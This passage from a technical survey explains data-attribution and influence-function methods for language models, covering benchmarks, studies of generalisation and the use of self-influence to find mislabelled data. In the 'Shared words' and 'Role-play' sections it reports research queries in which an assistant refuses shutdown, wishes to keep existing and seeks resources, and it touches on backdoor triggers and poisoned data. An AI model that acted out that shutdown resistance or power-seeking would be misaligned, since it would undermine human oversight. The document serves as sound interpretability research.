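$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{LO}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{LO}}$$

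The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy multiplies the log-odds gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. A token predicted at 0.99 therefore keeps 0.01 of its weight, while one predicted at 0.3 keeps 0.7. In a document about f2, the value v2 is the token that matters most, but after fine-tuning the model predicts it with great confidence, so its contribution to the document's score can be lost among those of a couple of hundred other tokens.

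*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* proposes computing the gradients of the training tokens from the log-odds instead of cross-entropy, and scoring a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. For one document that stated a sorting rule, the highest-scoring tokens under cross-entropy were the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With the log-odds gradient, the names of the queues scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

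In one test with distractors, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, using only the log-odds raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together increased average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The table shows recall before and after the changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. The changes don't apply to BM25 or to RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, because neither method uses gradients.

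| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The factor 1 − p is correct in the influence formula, because slightly reducing the weight of a token that the model predicts at 0.99 would change the trained parameters very little. But removing a document completely may mean that the model never learns the token. The same problem arose in the earlier two-parameter model, where the only example that taught b had an influence score of zero. The log-odds gradient stays large however confident the model is, so it can still identify the document that taught a fact after the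 model has learned it. However, a score based on this gradient no longer estimates the effect of a small change in the document's weight.

The benchmark is unusual in that every answer is a single token and the models lost much of their general ability during fine-tuning. The original model scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while the three fine-tuned models tested scored between 19.7% and 33.9%. The best number of top tokens varied between tasks, and a user who doesn't know the correct documents can't use recall to choose that number.

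### Checking the remedy by retraining

A method that is good at finding planted documents may not predict what happens when they are removed. To test this, the researchers returned to FTRACE-TREX and chose 50 facts that a small model had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for these facts, fine-tuned the model again and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. Models fine-tuned on all the data got 86% of the facts right on average.

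The table compares these drops with the share of annotated examples that each method removed. Annotated examples are those labelled as stating one of the facts. The log-odds rows use all the tokens because keeping only the top ten made little difference here.

| Examples removed | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
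| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| Gradient dot product | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |

The log-odds gradient increased the drop for all three methods, and made TRAK's drop 4.9 times as large. These results are stronger evidence for using that gradient than the recall figures are, because they come from real text and measure the effect of removal. Each result is an average over eight retrainings for the gradient methods, but only three for BM25 and the annotated examples.

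The most surprising result is in the last row, where removing every annotated example lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model could usually still answer without them. Saturation may explain part of this, since the pretrained model may have been close to knowing some of the facts. The annotations also miss sentences that only imply a fact. For example, Akyürek and colleagues note that a sentence about Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu also teaches that he was born in Hawaii.

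*TRAK* (2023) also used FTRACE-TREX. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding the annotated examples in the *TRAK* paper too, but removing the examples TRAK chose lowered accuracy more than removing those BM25 chose.

Some of the larger drops come from the model getting worse at a whole type of fact. Removing the examples chosen with the log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points. Some of the highest-ranked examples probably taught the model how to answer that kind of question. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was still about three times as large, and accuracy on facts with other relations hardly changed.

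### Training with and without a pattern

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pairs of GPT-2-type models that they had pretrained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on all the text, and the other on the same text without the sentences that their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it had probably learned the difference from the removed sentences.

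They studied four patterns:

- reflexive pronouns, such as "himself";
- words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation;
- the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?";
- quantifiers after "there are", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".

For each pair of sentences, they subtracted each training example's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one, then ranked the examples by the difference. This should cancel the influence of everything the two sentences have in common.

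For quantifiers after "there are", up to 86% of the top ten examples on the largest models contained the pattern. The best figures were about 51% for word order and for words that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives. For facts, precision was at most 35%. K-FAC did best on the grammatical patterns and TrackStar on the facts. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was the weakest overall.

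BM25 scored 100% on reflexives. When the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", subtracting their scores leaves a search for sentences that contain "himself", which is close to the definition of the pattern. BM25 equalled the best influence method on word order and did worse on everything else. The subtraction hurt BM25 on facts because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France", which finds any sentence about France whether or not it mentions Paris.

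Many of the other top examples were indirectly relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it can teach the model that "his" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that the method failed, since a model may learn to answer "France" partly because France is mentioned so often. Removing the whole set changed the model's preference, but that doesn't show how much any one sentence contributed, so high precision doesn't prove that the method succeeded either.

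The facts were especially hard to isolate. Removing the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points for the model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points for the Wikipedia model. Only 52 and 261 facts, respectively, met the requirement that the full model got them right and the filtered one got them wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed for each size of training set and searched samples of about 5 million sentences, so a different run or a complete search could change the results. Their models are also small, and influence may work differently in larger ones.

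The subtraction also requires a wrong sentence to compare with the right one, and someone investigating an ordinary output may not have a suitable wrong version. Ranking by the right sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers, word order and facts, but the comparison was essential for reflexives and words that need a negation.

### Breaking the overlap in wording

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of factual attribution in which shared words are less useful. They taught the model consistent false facts by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google. They then counted how many of the supporting documents appeared in each method's top 50.

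BM25 found between 24% and 31% of the responsible examples for three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The cosine similarity of gradients, which ignores their length, found between 49% and 63%. This reverses the earlier fact-tracing results and supports the suspicion that BM25 had benefited from the wording. Retraining experiments also showed that removing the examples found by attribution methods changed the model's factual predictions most.

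DATE-LM also tests how well methods filter out unsafe data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scored each method on how well it ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. RepSim scored 0.989 on the 8-billion-parameter model. When they added examples of safe refusals to similar requests, its score fell to 0.585, and the gradient methods' scores also fell. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods were partly detecting the style and topic of the unsafe examples instead of what made them harmful.

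No method did best on every task in DATE-LM. For choosing pretraining data, a simple classifier of educational value matched or beat gradient similarity, using about a tenth of the computation.

### A negative study and its limits

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions generally perform poorly on language models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models with low-rank adapters, then compared RepSim with LiSSA, the gradient dot product and DataInf, a fast approximation to the influence formula.

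In one test, a model was fine-tuned on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then asked for something harmful. The influence methods ranked a harmful example first for between 0.1% and 7.3% of queries on Llama 2, and for 10% to 21% on Mistral. RepSim did so for 97.7% on Llama 2 and 96% on Mistral. For a query about how to commit insider trading, LiSSA and the dot product both gave the highest score to an explanation of linear regression.

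RepSim also did better at finding examples with the same emotion or grammatical task as the query, and at finding poisoned examples that shared a particular trigger phrase. The influence methods worked well in easier cases. They matched arithmetic problems to others of the same type with 94% to 99% accuracy, and found poisoned examples fairly well when there was only one trigger.

These are serious failures, but they don't show that influence functions in general can't work. A randomly chosen example would be harmful 8% of the time, so a rate of 0.1% suggests a systematic bias rather than a weak signal. A few harmless examples with very long gradients could cause this bias, because the methods in this study used dot products, which tend to give larger scores to examples with longer gradients. In DATE-LM's factual test on the 8-billion-parameter model, the dot product found 23% of the correct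 documents, while cosine similarity found 63%.

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures. The first is that the Hessian of a fine-tuned model has low rank, so the damped inverse is almost a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature makes no difference. But this requires the damping to be much larger than the curvature, which low rank doesn't guarantee. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.59 on the functions before the log-odds change, compared with 0.07 for the dot product, so curvature can make a large difference even with low-rank adapters.

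The second reason is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the influence methods' accuracy varied widely between checkpoints. This agrees with the evidence that unfinished training weakens influence estimates.

The third is that changes in a model's parameters don't reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and left it almost as safe as before. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved them equally far but made it comply with 91% of harmful requests. However, an influence function multiplies the shift by the query gradient, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what we would expect if the shifts were at right angles (0.13 × √2 ≈ 0.18), so the difference in direction could account for their different effects.

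Another problem is that Li and colleagues counted examples as right answers if they were of the same kind as the query, assuming that these would be the most influential. This assumption is plausible for harmful data, because the model became unsafe only when the training set included it. They also fine-tuned models on the examples each method chose, and RepSim's choices gave better results on emotions and grammar. But they didn't measure the effects of removing individual examples, so RepSim may have succeeded mainly at recognising the category.

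The later benchmarks support this interpretation. RepSim's average recall on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark was at most 0.14, and it was zero with distractors. The distractors resembled the query more closely than the correct documents did, so RepSim, which relies on resemblance, ranked them first.

### Why the rankings change

BM25 does well when the correct documents share rare words with the query and the others don't, as in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. It does badly when an altered name removes this overlap. RepSim needs the correct documents to resemble the query more than the others do in the model's internal representations, and it fails when irrelevant texts have the same form as the query. Gradient methods can work without either kind of similarity, but they do badly on facts that the model already predicts confidently. A method's ranking therefore depends on the wording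 of the queries and on how thoroughly the model has learned the answers.

A method's score also depends on the number of candidates. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each query had 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They blame much of the failure on the way TRAK calculates its gradients and on its lack of normalisation. These faults lowered the score much less in the small set of candidates, because fewer irrelevant texts could outrank the right one by chance.

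In the search of the pretraining corpus, long documents had large gradients and ranked above relevant ones. Normalising the gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252. But normalisation can give short texts too much weight. Sindlinger and colleagues say this is why, in the models they trained, 22% of the top examples for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

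The distractors in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark were about 12 tokens long, while the correct documents averaged more than 200. Averaging the score over all tokens therefore favoured the distractors. With the log-odds gradient, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.18 when it averaged the token scores and 0.99 when it summed them. TrackStar's recall stayed at 0.13 even when it used only the top tokens, possibly because its normalisation still favoured the short distractors, though the researchers haven't confirmed this.

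## What influential examples show about how language models generalise

Attribution can also help to explain how a model generalises from its training data. Researchers choose an output, rank the training documents by their influence on it and read the most influential ones. These should include near-copies of the output if the model was reciting, or the same content in other words if it was paraphrasing. Documents that solve similar problems with different details would suggest that the model had learned a method.

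### Copying and concentration

Grosse and colleagues began this line of work for large language models in 2023. To make sure they would notice copying, they used six famous passages as queries, including one from the Gettysburg Address and the first line of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential training sequences for these queries all contained near-identical text. In the AI assistant's ordinary replies, they found no clear case of a copied sentence or of a paragraph that followed a training text's flow of ideas.

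On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But no single sequence dominated. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a sequence with a score above 1. A score of 0.1 means another copy of the sequence would make the completion about 1.1 times as probable, so it would take a great many such sequences to explain a long reply.

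But low scores alone don't rule out memorisation. The top sequence for the line from *Anna Karenina* was a book review that quotes it in full, yet its score was only 0.009, because one more copy of a line that the model already predicts confidently changes its prediction little. The top sequences for ordinary replies contained no copies of those replies, which is better evidence against memorisation. The unfiltered search covered only part of the corpus, but a separate search that filtered the data by shared words, which should find copies easily, found none either.

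### Shared words and shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared the top sequences for the same query across model sizes. One query was the shutdown reply, in which the assistant says it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with this query but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to existing under their own authority. Another argued that an Israeli coalition government had no right to continue existing.

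For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal says that it enjoys working with human beings and asks the departing crew why they can't stay. The second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who finds a snake watching him. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme of wanting to go on living. The Hal scene fits that theme well, but the desert scene is less convincing because a lot of fiction puts someone in danger, and a reader already looking for the theme will find it there.

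In a second query, a user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness module proposes a deal in which it may give a very helpful but slightly harmful answer now, and the harmlessness module may give a very harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant calls this a terrible idea that would encourage a race to the bottom. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequence was a complaint about parody that happened to contain the words "race to the bottom". For the largest model, it was a discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives, with the example of a cleaning robot that damages the floor by trying a wire brush. This passage is on the right subject but doesn't mention a bargain between modules.

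These comparisons depend on people judging similarity by eye. Grosse and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarise the top sequences for seven queries and explain how they related to the query, and the workers found most of the sequences relevant. But the workers saw only high-scoring sequences, so we don't know how often they would have found a connection to a random one. Some published examples are also not the highest-ranked result. For a query about paperclips, the main example for the largest model ranked fourth.

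An experiment with translations relies less on judgement. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query and a query about the composition of water into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the top English sequences influenced the translated versions. The influence was close to zero for the smallest model and increased with model size. Shared words can't explain this influence, since the English sequences and the translated queries have almost none in common.

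The type of match also varied between layers. One query consisted of the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index". When the researchers counted influence from only the upper third or only the lower third of the layers, the most influential training sequence contained the index's name. When they counted only the middle third, it was a text about trade deficits, household income and consumer confidence that did not contain the name.

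All this evidence comes from influence scores. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a model without the thematically related sequences, so they didn't test whether larger models depend on them. Sindlinger and colleagues, who trained models with and without certain sentences, found a similar trend for reflexive pronouns. With more training data and larger models, more of the most influential sentences contained related constructions instead of reflexives.

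### The order of the words

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the most influential training sequences for the query about the first US president, "first President of the United States" always came before "George Washington". To test whether the order mattered, they invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", wrote many versions of the sentence, and calculated the influence each would have as a training example.

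Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence then left the score unchanged, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its connection with the presidency. Translation showed the same pattern. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on a query that translated English into Mandarin. Swapping the order reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

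Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model starts in its lower layers when it processes words it has already read, but must work out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would therefore change how the lower layers represent the name, without making the upper layers more likely to produce it.

This controlled experiment tested only the influence scores, because the researchers never trained a model on the invented sentences. They point out that a model might still learn to connect the two orders through larger changes during training, which influence scores miss.

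### Role-play

In three of the queries, the assistant behaved like a misaligned AI. In one it refused to be shut down, in another it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources, and in the third it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out. For the shutdown refusal, the largest model's most influential training sequences were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things. For the other two replies, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.

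Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was probably imitating such texts, though not word for word. If it had worked out for itself that survival would help it reach its goals, they would have expected some of the most influential training sequences to be about complex plans, and they found none. They call this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan could come from so many examples that none of them ranks near the top.

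One of the articles explains that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. A model could learn from this article how fictional AIs talk, or it could learn the argument itself. The influence score would be high either way, so it can't show which of these the model learned. The scores also leave out fine-tuning, so they can't explain why the assistant gave such replies instead of ordinary ones.

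### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. They used two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them correctly, and 40 reasoning questions that it could solve reliably. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer, including its written-out steps.

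For reasoning questions, the documents' scores often correlated across questions of the same type. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. Scores for different factual questions mostly didn't correlate. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign of procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to carry out a method. For the slope questions, they found documents that explained the method in code or equations. One was a JavaScript function that computes

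$$m = \frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}$$

Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

Two slope questions have much more in common than a question about the tallest mountain and one about when a library opened, so we would expect some difference between the two kinds of question. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. Superficial resemblance is thus unlikely to explain the whole effect, though they think the formatting of the steps caused some of it.

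They then searched each question's top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample, for the answer. The table shows how often they found it.

| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The lower figure for facts in the larger model doesn't show that it relies less on such documents, because its questions were more obscure. For reasoning, the researchers checked whether answers were missing from the top 500 only because the sample didn't contain them. In other documents, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and a complete answer for one. For slopes and equations, they found only three steps. The evidence that the models didn't rely on available answers is therefore much stronger for arithmetic.

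Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the loss on the answer, and their influence varied less between reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on a more general set of documents. They think it unlikely that the models instead learned to reason from a few rare documents that the sample missed, because the top documents were clearly relevant and the correlations were strong. It also seems implausible that a model would need rare documents to learn to multiply small numbers, but only a search of the whole corpus could rule out this explanation.

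The researchers ran one retraining experiment, on the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the most influential examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports using influence scores in general, but the researchers did not retrain a model without the documents about slopes.

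*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) changes the pretraining data and finds that training first on abstract data generated by algorithms improves later training on language, code and mathematics. But "procedural" here describes how the data were made, so the experiments don't test whether models learn methods from documents that explain them.

### Topics and formats instead of documents

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged scores over large groups of documents because they considered scores for individual documents too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support which abilities. They studied OLMo3-7B, an open model whose training data include about 1.26 billion different documents. They sorted these documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as question-and-answer forum pages about literature.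 They then sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, scored them with TrackStar and averaged the scores in each bin.

Averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller if the errors are independent. It doesn't remove errors that the documents in a bin share, for instance because of their length or format. The average also describes a typical document in the bin, not the bin's total contribution. The largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a rare kind of text can have the highest average even if it contributed little overall.

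The researchers compared four multiple-choice tests. The table shows how each test's scores across the bins correlate with those for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations. It also shows the score of the bin that combines literature with customer support, in standard deviations from the test's average across bins. The last column gives the results of an unlearning experiment.

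| Test | Ability | Correlation with SocialIQA | Literature and customer support | Extra drop in accuracy after targeted unlearning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | | +16.0 | 1.60 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.06 | −7.3 | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | 0.22 | −1.9 | −0.26 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | 0.09 | −5.8 | 0.20 |

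The other three tests correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, so knowledge of social science looks more like scientific knowledge than like social reasoning, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) points out. Literature, writing about social life and customer support helped with SocialIQA, while technical documentation helped with the other three tests.

One bin accounts for much of this contrast. The squared standardised scores across the 576 bins add up to 576, and for SocialIQA the literature and customer-support bin alone contributes 256 (16²). Without that bin, SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests rise to roughly 0.35 to 0.37. That is still far below 0.76, so these scores do show a difference, but a smaller one than the reported correlations suggest.

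Matlin and colleagues also found a sharper split between social and scientific material for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest difference for any topic was 0.91 standard deviations between the two reasoning tests and 0.63 between the two knowledge tests. But both knowledge tests are parts of MMLU and share a question format, while the reasoning tests come from separate benchmarks, so question style could explain some of the sharper split for reasoning.

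HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page, reports a test of the map using unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen documents. For each topic, the test compared forgetting the 200 most influential documents with forgetting 1,000 random ones, using three random seeds. Forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by a median of 1.6 points more than forgetting the random ones. The effect was weak for scientific knowledge and not statistically significant for social knowledge. For scientific reasoning, forgetting the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

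Unlearning changes the parameters so that the loss on the documents rises, which is not the same as never having trained on them. If their gradients point in the same direction as the benchmark's, the loss on the benchmark should usually rise too, whether or not the model learned the ability from them. The test should therefore favour documents chosen by gradient similarity, which makes the poor results on three of the four benchmarks more worrying. Matlin and colleagues report that the unlearning effect also holds for two other open models, but that the influential bins differ between models and their training data.

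### Retraining without indirect evidence

The strongest evidence from intervention comes from much smaller models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. After excluding sentences that their filters identified as direct examples of the pattern, they selected the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the corpus.

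They then retrained each model without those sentences, keeping the same initial parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing the random ones did, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The median extra drop was about 12 points, and the largest was 44.

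Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared words don't explain the result. The influential sentences also mattered mainly for the pattern they were chosen for, rather than for grammar in general. Removing those chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, and on other patterns by 0.3.

One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", and its incorrect version ended in "itself". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence difficult. In general, the influential sentences shared more of a pattern's structure than random sentences did. This is good evidence that the models learned difficult constructions partly from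 simpler, related ones.

Some of the evidence counted as "indirect" was nearly direct. For agreement between words such as "those" and a plural noun, the filter removed only sentences with nouns from the test's own word list, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence although it is the same construction with a different noun. Dai and colleagues also didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed. The largest drops tended to be for patterns that the models had barely learned, where a small change in the data might easily change the models' preference. The experiment also tests the 60,000 sentences only as a group.

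## Finding outliers, mislabelled examples and poisoned data

Someone checking a dataset for errors often has no particular model output to explain, but they can use each training example as its own query. An attribution method then estimates how much worse the model would predict the example if it hadn't trained on it. This estimate is the example's self-influence. Without the example, the model still predicts it well if it can learn the same thing from other examples, but the loss on it rises sharply if nothing else in the data supports it.

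### How self-influence works

Using the training example z as the query turns the influence formula into

$$\Delta(z,z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The score can't be negative if the curvature is positive in every direction. In the four-number model, which predicts 4, the Hessian is 1, so the score is a quarter of the squared gradient.

| Value removed | Squared gradient | Self-influence | Actual rise in its own loss |
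|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 36 | 9 | 14 |

The 10 is clearly the outlier. All four scores are too low by the same factor, so the ranking is correct.

Ranking the values by training loss would give the same order here, because all four have the same leverage. In linear regression, self-influence is the squared error multiplied by the leverage. Suppose a model misses two points by 2 each, and their leverages are 0.1 and 0.5. Both have a loss of 2, but their self-influences are 0.4 and 2, and removing them would raise their losses by 0.47 and 6. The second point had pulled the fitted line towards itself, so its loss was no higher than the first point's.

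Self-influence also misses a point that pulls the model's fit strongly enough towards itself. For example, a model might miss a point with a leverage of 0.99 by 10 when trained without it, but by only 0.1 when trained with it. The point's self-influence is then about 0.01, although removing it would raise the loss on it by about 50. A mislabelled example that a large network has memorised may get a low score for the same reason.

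*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) deals with overconfidence by scaling down the model's outputs before turning them into probabilities. If the model gives one of two labels a probability of 0.99, halving the outputs reduces it to about 0.91, which keeps the gradient from nearly vanishing. The paper scores a labelled example by adding its loss to its average self-influence over labels drawn from the model's predictions. This score matched or beat strong baselines at detecting wrong labels.

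### Mislabelled examples

Koh and Liang introduced this use of influence functions with a spam filter, a logistic regression model trained on the word counts of 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, then simulated a person checking some of the emails and correcting any flipped labels. Checking the emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest training loss or checking at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels. The self-influence ranking used no test data, so someone with only the training set could produce it.

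Curvature may not be needed for this task. When the query is the training example itself, TracIn adds up the squared lengths of the example's gradients at several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, without using curvature. *f-INE* (2025) compared methods on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong. Its own method, which accounts for the randomness of training, was on average 0.05% better than TracIn, 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK. TracIn may have benefited from checkpoints saved before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

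*Integrated Influence* (2025) ran a smaller test, with 1,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 10% of the labels flipped. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correct one. All the methods had similar AUCs, so the length of the gradient may be nearly as good as a full influence calculation for finding random label errors in images.

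The evidence for language models is thinner. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, with low-rank adapters on five two-label classification tasks. It flipped 20% of the training labels and tested how well influence scores separated them from the correct ones. But it compared methods of calculating influence only with one another, not with the training loss, so we can't tell from the experiment whether calculating influence justifies the extra computation.

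Errors in an assistant's training data may also be harder to find than flipped labels. A 200-token response might contain one wrong date, and the gradient of that date would be mixed with the gradients of 199 ordinary tokens. A high average loss could just mean that the response is about an unusual subject.

The training loss takes less computation than self-influence. It needs only a forward pass, while a gradient takes about three times as much computation. Self-influence also needs an inverse-curvature calculation for every example, because every example is a query. With the 2,000 LiSSA steps that Klochkov and Liu recommend for Mistral, 10,000 fine-tuning examples would take 20 million steps. EK-FAC avoids repeating these steps for each example.

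### Errors and rare examples

The 10 in the four-number model could be a typing error for 1.0, or it could be a correct measurement from a group that the data barely cover. Its self-influence is 9 either way. Deleting it would worsen the prediction for the test value 8, which it helps the most.

Correct but unusual examples can also get high self-influence scores in text classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) ranked sentences from film reviews by self-influence and measured the share of their phrases that were positive. Among negative sentences, this share was 35.8% in the highest-scoring tenth, 23.2% overall and 14.9% in the lowest-scoring tenth. Among positive sentences, it was lower in the highest-scoring tenth (74.0%) than in the lowest (94.5%). For example, a sentence that praises the cast and the photography before calling the film a bore would be unusual but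 correctly labelled as negative.

Removing the examples with the highest self-influence lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. If most of them had been errors, removing them should have helped. Feldman and Zhang found a similar effect when they removed memorised images.

Removing a small group of ordinary cases from a dataset can cause a model to make errors, as Koh and Liang showed with a medical example. They trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

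For one of these misclassified children, the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had been readmitted to hospital were harmful and the fourth was helpful. The model's coefficients would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Influence scores pointed to the relevant records, but those records contained no errors. The model misclassified the child because Koh and Liang had deleted other children's records from the training data.

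A search for mislabelled examples can also return unusual ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) deliberately flipped some training labels, then used influence functions to find the ten training images most harmful to the prediction for a misclassified test image. All ten had flipped labels when the test image was a handwritten digit, but only three did when it was a chest X-ray, and the harmful images there included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. These are single test images, but they illustrate why results on clean digits may be too optimistic for messier data.

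When few examples are mislabelled, a method can find every error and still flag mostly correct examples. Suppose 1% of a dataset is mislabelled, another 4% is correct but rare, and a method flags all of both. Four out of five flagged examples are then correct. Experiments that flip 10% or 20% of the labels hide much of this problem because they make errors so common. A high score is therefore a good reason to have a person check an example, but not to delete it automatically.

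### Poisoned examples that support one another

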